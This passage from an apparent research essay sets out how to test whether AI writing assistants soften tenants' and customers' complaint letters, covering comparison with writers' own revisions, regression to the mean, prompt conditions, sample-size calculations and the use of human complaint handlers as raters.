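A positive result means that the model softened that part more than the writer did. Suppose that the tenant, working alone, had revised the letter like this:

> My boiler has been broken for 23 days. You promised twice to send an engineer, but nobody came. Please repair it by Friday, or I will contact the council.

| Part | Draft | Tenant's revision | AI revision | Model's own contribution |
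|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blame | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Demand | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Deadline | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Consequence | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Emotion | 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The AI version looks less emotional than the draft but is slightly more emotional than the tenant's revision, because the tenant removed "fed up" entirely, while the model replaced it with "concern". The model's actual effect was to remove the deadline and the mention of the council, and to weaken the blame and the demand.

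The essays that Abdulhai and colleagues used show that this comparison is practical, because they include each student's own revision of the draft that the models revised. On one measure of how much the mix of words changed from the first draft, the students mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3, while Claude Haiku averaged 0.476. Because any revision changes words, the whole 0.476 shouldn't be attributed to the model. In a study of complaints, people should revise their drafts before they see an AI version, so that they don't borrow from it.

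The human revision also helps account for *regression to the mean*, the tendency of extreme measurements to be followed by more ordinary ones. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* traces the idea to Francis Galton, who noticed that very tall parents tend to have children shorter than themselves, and warns that without an equivalent comparison group, regression to the mean can easily be mistaken for the effect of a programme.

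A study of only the angriest drafts could overstate how much AI softens them. Suppose that 100 drafts all deserve 6 out of 10 for anger, but chance pushes half of the scores up to 8 and the other half down to 4. If a researcher keeps the drafts that scored 8 and has new raters score them unedited, the average will be 6, so the drafts will appear to have lost two points of anger. If AI revisions of those drafts then average 4 and human revisions average 5, the apparent fall from 8 to 4 consists of two points from chance, one from ordinary editing and one from the model.

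Röttger and colleagues found that AI made writers seem 18.3 points more confident when their own paragraphs had seemed unusually unconfident, but only 2.6 points more confident when those paragraphs had already seemed very confident. AI may well help hesitant writers most, but regression to the mean could produce some of this pattern by itself.

Comparing a person's revision with the model's can still mislead if the person's anger fades between drafting and revising. *Considerations for Issues of Regression to the Mean and Contextual Effects*, on trials of pain treatments, explains that testing two conditions on the same people should expose both to about the same regression, unless a person starts the first one during a flare-up. Similarly, a tenant who drafts a complaint while angry in the morning may be calmer when revising it that evening, whereas the model has only the morning's text.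 The tenant's revision would then be unusually mild and make the model's softening look too small. Researchers could reduce this bias by having people revise straight away and by including mild drafts as well as furious ones.

### Instructions, inputs and writers

Participants should have real complaints that they have not yet sent, since people with nothing at stake may accept any fluent letter. Each participant would supply notes and a finished draft. Researchers could give both to every model with every instruction, without asking the writer for anything more. Four instructions, two kinds of input and three models would give 24 versions of each complaint.

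| Instruction | What the writer asked for | What would count as an unrequested loss |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the grammar | Fewer errors | A fall in any of the five scores |
| Improve this letter | Clearer writing | A fall in blame, demand, deadline or consequence |
| Make it more professional | A calmer, more formal tone | A weaker demand or a missing deadline |
| Make it firmer | More force | A fall in any of the five scores |

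Asking a model for a firm letter tests whether it softens complaints only by default. If it keeps the writer's deadline when asked for firmness but drops it when asked to improve the letter, users can fix the problem with a better prompt. If it removes a threat when asked to "make it more professional", the change is harder to classify, and only the writer can say whether it was a loss.

Researchers can't assign participants a level of fluency, so they need to treat it separately. They could recruit both fluent and less fluent writers of English and test everyone's unaided writing first. Someone who struggles with English may leave out a consequence because they lack the words, and an assistant might supply it. The same assistant might remove the consequence from a fluent writer's letter. If the results were averaged, these changes could cancel out and look like no effect. Less fluent participants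 should record their intentions in whichever language they know best, so that raters can compare the letter with what they meant as well as what they managed to write.

### Clearer but equally fierce

Shin and colleagues' experiments lacked a version as clear as the assistant's and as forceful as the draft. For the customer with the $35 overdraft fee, it might read:

> On 3 May, you charged me a $35 overdraft fee. I had deposited $200 the day before and have the receipt. This is theft. Refund the $35 by Friday, or I will close my account.

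A fourth version, softened but still muddled, completes the set. The relief rates in this table are invented.

| | Force of the draft | Softened |
|---|---|---|
| Muddled | 40% (the draft) | 36% |
| Clear | 49% | 45% (the usual AI rewrite) |

The full table shows that clarity raised the rate of relief by nine percentage points and softening lowered it by four. If researchers compared only the draft with the usual AI rewrite, they would see just the net rise from 40% to 45%, and might conclude that softening did no harm.

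Human editors could write the clear, fierce versions. A model might also be able to write them, using an instruction adapted from *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026), a study of AI agents playing social-deduction games. The study's paraphrasing instructions require the model to keep "politeness, directness, certainty and interpersonal stance exactly as in the original". They also forbid simplifying, so researchers would have to relax that rule. Raters should then check that the new version is as clear as the usual rewrite and as forceful as the draft.

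The unaltered instruction is also useful because it would produce the same complaint in different but equally forceful words, which would show how much handlers' decisions vary when only the phrasing changes.

### Asking the writer again

Writers' own judgements matter because a change they knowingly wanted is not an unintended loss. But Röttger and colleagues asked people to choose between their own paragraph and the AI's right after they had edited the AI's, and most preferred the AI's. People may choose differently later, when the polish is less fresh in their minds.

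A day later, participants could read their own revision, the usual AI rewrite and the clear, fierce version, unlabelled and in random order. They would say which letter best expresses what they meant and, separately, which they would send. A tenant might reasonably answer that the fierce letter better expresses what they meant but that it would be wiser to send the polite one.

If researchers wait a day before asking people which letter they prefer, some will choose a mild one because they have calmed down and now mean something milder. To allow for this, researchers could ask half of the participants immediately and compare everyone's choice with the intentions they recorded at the start. They should also ask about specific omissions, such as "Did you want to leave out the deadline?", because a person can prefer a letter as a whole without noticing that the deadline is missing.

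### Decisions by real handlers

The readers should have worked as complaint handlers. They would see one version of each complaint and decide whether to grant a remedy, how much to pay and how soon to act. They would not know the purpose of the study or whether AI was involved. Speed matters because a tenant who asks for a prompt boiler repair does not get it if the landlord agrees to do it next month. Handlers should also have account records, a policy to apply and a limited budget, so that paying one complainant more leaves less for another.

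Such a study has to be large. To compare two relief rates, p₁ and p₂, the usual formula for the number of letters in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the expected size. For a rise from 40% to 45%, the bracket is 0.24 + 0.2475 = 0.4875 and the squared difference is 0.0025, so each group needs about 1,530 letters.

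| Relief rates compared | Letters needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 40% and 50% | About 385 |
| 40% and 45% | About 1,530 |
| 40% and 42% | About 9,490 |

Testing four versions with 1,530 letters each would require 6,120 decisions, or 612 handlers reading ten letters apiece. Detecting the invented four-point loss from softening (49% to 45%) would require about 2,440 letters per version, or roughly half that if the researchers also used the two muddled versions to estimate it.

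The formula treats every decision as independent. Showing 20 complaints to hundreds of handlers would produce enough decisions but reveal little about complaints in general, because softening may hurt one letter's chances and help another's. The study therefore needs hundreds of different complaints.

A field trial would be more realistic. An advice charity could randomly give each client one of two assistants, identical except that one has instructions to keep every demand, deadline and consequence. The charity would then record what the clients' landlords did. Clients would approve each letter before sending it, so nobody would have to send one they thought too weak.

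### Why models can't stand in for the handlers

Having models make the 6,120 decisions would be far cheaper, but the study is about how people react to forceful complaints. In Glikson and colleagues' experiments, the effect of anger depended on whether readers felt threatened and how they viewed power. A model has no job to lose and doesn't get worn down by a hard day. If told to play a nervous clerk, it would guess how such a person would react, and the study needs to test whether such guesses are right.

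Models used as judges may also share the biases of the assistants whose letters they judge. The stronger judges in Nguyen and colleagues' game tended to favour tact, so they could rate a softened letter highly for qualities that a landlord would ignore. Averaging the ratings of more models would not remove a bias that most of them share.

Models also differ in how often they award money. Priest told two models that firms pay money in about 3% of cases, but GPT-4o-mini awarded it in 8.6% of decisions and GPT-5-mini in 11.4%. The two models were given different rewrites of the same complaints, which may explain some of the gap between them.

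Models could still help with pilot tests, for example by finding prompts that usually make an assistant delete deadlines. If a company uses a model to decide complaints, that model is the right reader for a study of that company.

### Results that would settle the question

The researchers should define softening in advance, because five scores and 24 versions allow many comparisons, some of which could show an effect by chance. The main test should use the prompt "Improve this letter", because it neither requires a calmer tone nor limits the model to corrections.

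| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| AI revisions score lower than human ones for blame, demand, deadline or consequence, and writers say they did not want the loss | Assistants soften complaints |
| AI revisions score lower only for emotion | Assistants make complaints calmer but leave the claims and demands intact |
| AI revisions score about the same as human ones, or higher, on every part | Assistants do not soften complaints more than their writers would |
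| Handlers grant more to the clear, fierce version than to the usual rewrite | Softening reduces practical force, even if AI helps overall |
| Handlers grant less to the clear, fierce version | Softening helps complainants |

A study could find no softening and still miss a small effect. With 1,530 letters in each group and identical relief rates, the margin of error on the difference would be about 3.5 percentage points either way. That would rule out a five-point loss but not a two-point one, which would leave 20,000 more people without a remedy across a million complaints. The average score for wording would also barely move if assistants dropped the deadline from one letter in 50, so researchers should also report how many letters completely lost a part such as the deadline.
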